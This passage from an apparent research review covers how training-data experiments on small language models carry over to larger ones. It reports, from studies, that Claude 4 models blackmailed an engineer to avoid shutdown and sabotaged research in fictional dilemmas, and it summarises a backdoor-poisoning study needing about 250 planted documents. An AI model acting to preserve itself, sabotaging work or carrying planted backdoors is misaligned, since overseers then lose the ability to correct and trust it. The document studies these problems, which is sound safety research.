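The clearest example of a size threshold in Pythia is the link between how often something appears in the training text and how well a model answers questions about it. To test this on arithmetic, Biderman and colleagues counted how often each number from 0 to 99 had appeared in a model's training text so far, and compared that count with the model's average accuracy on sums or products starting with that number. For trivia, they counted how often the main names in a question and its answer had appeared.

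After step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training, accuracy began to correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data for models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. This correlation was largely absent in smaller models. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of numbers and the least common tenth widened as training continued.

The smaller models may have shown no link between term frequency and accuracy only because their accuracy was too low. Models under 1 billion parameters performed poorly even late in training and with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy that stays close to zero for both common and rare terms can't correlate with frequency. Measuring the probability that these models assign to the right answer might have revealed the link, and anyone could check this with the public checkpoints.

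The result is also only a correlation, since no one retrained a model with the frequencies changed. Common numbers may be easier for other reasons. The number 10, for example, appears often and is easy to multiply by.

Evidence from retraining suggests that 2.8 billion parameters is not a general threshold for frequency to matter. Nadkarni and colleagues kept a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from learning facts by removing every document that contained either of the names in a fact. Those facts were probably easier than most trivia questions, so the size at which frequency starts to matter may depend on how hard the question is.

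Thresholds are one reason that performance on individual tasks is hard to predict. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that a model's average performance over many tasks follows its prediction error closely, and left the prediction of individual tasks to later work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same models and looked at 46 tasks one at a time. They looked for a smooth relationship such as

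y = a × exp(cx) + b

where y is the score on the task and x is a measure of prediction error on held-out text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much to show a clear one, or jumped suddenly.

The 39% can vary between sets of language models. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in the models behind that figure but improved smoothly in the DataDecide models, though the two studies used different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their prediction errors covered too narrow a range. More repeat runs might also make some of the noisy tasks predictable.

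A task whose scores change irregularly with model size does little harm to a comparison between two arms at one size. Extrapolating the difference between the arms to a larger size is riskier, because each arm's score may follow its own irregular path. The choice of held-out text can also matter. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on two different corpora swapped ranks when Lourie, Hu and Cho measured prediction error on computer code instead of web text.

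### Seeds and the order of the training text

Variation between seeds changes with model size, which affects how many repeat runs an experiment needs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* measured the difference between two models' next-token probabilities, p and q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

The sum runs over every possible next token s, and the result is zero if the models agree exactly. In the PolyPythias models, agreement barely changed until step 16. The models then grew more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is overall. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they grew apart again because each began to use context in its own way, even though they all got better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly converged, while the smallest finished training about as far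 apart as they had started.

A team that measures seed noise in a tiny model could therefore overestimate how many runs it needs with a larger one. But this evidence covers only models up to 410 million parameters, and runs that agree on next-token probabilities may still score differently on the behavior a team wants to study, such as gender bias.

The point in training at which a model sees a text may also matter more at some sizes than at others. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied whether early training makes it harder for a model to learn what comes later. They compared a model trained on the target material from the start with one trained on something else first:

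gap = final loss with other material first − final loss with target material first

In small image classifiers, starting training on images with random labels made a large difference to classification errors in narrow networks and almost none in wide ones. The language models had 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They spent the first half of training on either English or other text (code, mathematics, German or Finnish), and the second half mostly on English. At all three sizes, models that started on other text had a higher final loss on English.

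Unlike the image experiment, the language experiment gave larger models more training data, so a larger model also had more to learn. This may explain why the gap persisted.

But the language experiment changed the amount of English as well as the order. The second half was 75% English, so English made up 87.5% of all training in one arm and 37.5% in the other. A model trained on 2.3 times as much English should predict English better, whatever the order. Harwani and Zheng judged that each half was long enough for learning to level off, which would reduce this problem. That is doubtful for the largest model, which trained on 1.4 billion bytes in total, or 1.4 bytes per parameter, compared with roughly 80 at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Giving both arms the same text in a different order would have been a better test.

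If small models do have more trouble learning late material, a partial rerun on a small model near the end of training would understate what the same edit does to a large model. That would fit the Pythia pronoun experiment, where the late swap had a larger effect in larger models. The pattern was reversed in the OLMo pronoun experiment, so the question is still open.

### Number of documents or share of the text

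Some apparent effects of model size come from how researchers scale an edit to the training text. They can hold either the number of altered documents or their share of the text constant across model sizes, and the two choices can give different results.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated these in a study of backdoors, which are hidden responses that a model gives only when its prompt contains a particular phrase. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three different numbers of planted documents and three seeds for each condition. Larger models got proportionally more ordinary text. To vary the share of planted documents without changing model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of ordinary text.

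About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, although their share of the training text was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviors.

This result shows how a team could mistake an effect of the number of documents for an effect of model size. Suppose a behavior needs 250 documents of this length, and the team makes them 0.001% of the training text at every model size. The smallest model would get about 70 documents and the largest about 1,500, so the behavior would appear only in the larger models and would seem to depend on their size.

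*Hubble* seems to show the opposite, because models memorized a passage less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. But the two studies measured different things. The passages in *Hubble* competed with a lot of similar text. A backdoor depends on a phrase that hardly ever occurs elsewhere, so ordinary text does little to make the model unlearn the response. This may explain why extra text mattered so much less for backdoors, but no experiment has tested it directly.

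For most edits to training data, nobody knows whether the effect depends on the number of edited documents or on their share of the training text. The added documents in *Alignment Pretraining* made up about 1% of the training text, or 5.5 billion tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same share would be 150 billion tokens. A team that wants to apply such a result to a larger model should train models at a few small sizes, keeping the number fixed across sizes in one set of runs and the share fixed in another.

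### How frontier training differs

The gap is easiest to measure in data. The larger *Hubble* corpus is 3.7 times the Chinchilla recommendation for the 8-billion-parameter model, but *Hubble* notes that Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as much text. The largest known training run used about 10,000 times as much compute as any model in a published matched pair whose training texts differ.

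With more data, a model can learn the same thing from more sources, so removing one may have less effect than it did in a small experiment.

The order of the data also differs. Developers often begin with general text and later add more code, mathematics and examples of tool use. Harwani and Zheng acknowledge that their main experiments mostly put the specialized text first. They also used only two kinds of text, whereas a real run may have many stages.

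Post-training adds a larger difference. A frontier model answers users in a consistent character, reasons at length before it replies, and uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Researchers trained most of these abilities with reinforcement learning, and small public models lack them or have only weak versions.

### Experiments by laboratories on their own models

Companies can narrow this gap by running comparisons on their own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several that Anthropic ran after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model acting as an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

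The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and tested them on three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often the models misbehaved on average.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model declining to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
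| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the dilemmas with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | About 3 million | 19% |

All these models started from the same trained model, so the comparisons are well controlled for a study of this size. The gap between 19% and about 1% is especially informative because the two sets of advice differ only in whether Claude revised the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for its character. The quality of the answers mattered much more than their number.

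The advice also came from ordinary conversations in which the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do, but training on it still changed how the model acted as an agent. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Training on similar dilemmas had improved the test scores without improving the underlying behavior as much. A team that had measured only the test scores would have thought the large set of dilemmas was just as good as the advice.

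Kutasov and colleagues also started from pretrained models and added synthetic documents before the usual chat training. Documents about Anthropic's principles, combined with stories about AI systems that behave well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, fiction about admirable AI characters worked much less well than documents that resembled the test. The stronger model used by Kutasov and colleagues may have generalized more from fiction, but the stories and the tests also differed, and nobody has varied model size alone.

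Besides looking for ways to stop the bad behavior, the researchers considered whether their rewards had encouraged it, whether it had spread from other parts of training, or whether safety training had left a gap that the model filled with expectations from its pretraining text. They favor the last explanation because nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had used conversations without tools. Misbehavior also fell during reinforcement learning, which counts against rewards as the cause.

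Anthropic has good but indirect evidence that stories about dangerous AI in the pretraining text caused the behavior. Adding helpful documents can reduce a behavior whatever caused it. To test this explanation, Anthropic would have to remove the stories and pretrain the model again.

The study also shows why results from small text predictors may not apply to agents. Safety training on conversations was enough while people mostly used Claude for conversation, but it did not reliably carry over to scenarios with tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training tasks reduced misbehavior considerably, even though the tools weren't useful for those tasks. The model also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, a difference that a base model with no trained character could not have shown.

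A separate project tested whether researchers can develop alignment methods on small models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported work by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, who had Claude search for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. In one series of runs on the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap between the model's original scores on tests of deception and a perfect score. Its best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had developed them on.

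Anthropic then ran a new search on a production model instead of testing the methods found on the small models. Over 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. The best one closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for automated searches, but it does not show that a method found on a 2-billion-parameter model would work on Opus. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

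Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, because Anthropic has not released the weights or the training data. The published comparisons either change only later training or train an existing model on added documents. No company appears to have published a comparison of two frontier models pretrained from scratch on text with one difference.

### Which findings to apply to larger models

Claims that a change in training can have a certain kind of effect are the safest to extend from small models to larger ones. For example, swapping pronouns in part of the training text reduced measured gender bias at four sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 2, and there is little reason to think a larger text predictor would not be affected. Claims about how models learn simple skills, and in what order, also have fairly good support, though most of it comes from Pythia.

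Numbers are much less safe to extrapolate to larger models. The size of an effect, the number of documents needed to produce it, the training step at which it appears and the noise between seeds have each changed with model size in at least one study. A team needs to measure such a number at several sizes before extrapolating it, and even a clear trend across three or four small models covers only a tiny part of the distance to a frontier model.

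Failing to find an effect in a small model is weak evidence against that effect when the model can hardly do the task. For instance, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model would be useless for testing which texts teach logical deduction. A null result is more informative if the model performs well and a continuous score shows no difference.

Claims about how assistants and agents behave are the riskiest to extrapolate from small pretrained models, because later training can weaken or reverse an effect and a change in setting can expose new problems. For such claims, comparing versions of a capable existing model is usually better than running a cleaner comparison on small models trained from scratch. The Pythia experiment gives good reason to expect that pronouns in the training text influence whether a larger text predictor writes "she" after "nurse", but researchers would have to test a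 frontier assistant directly to learn whether it treats male and female applicants for a nursing job differently.
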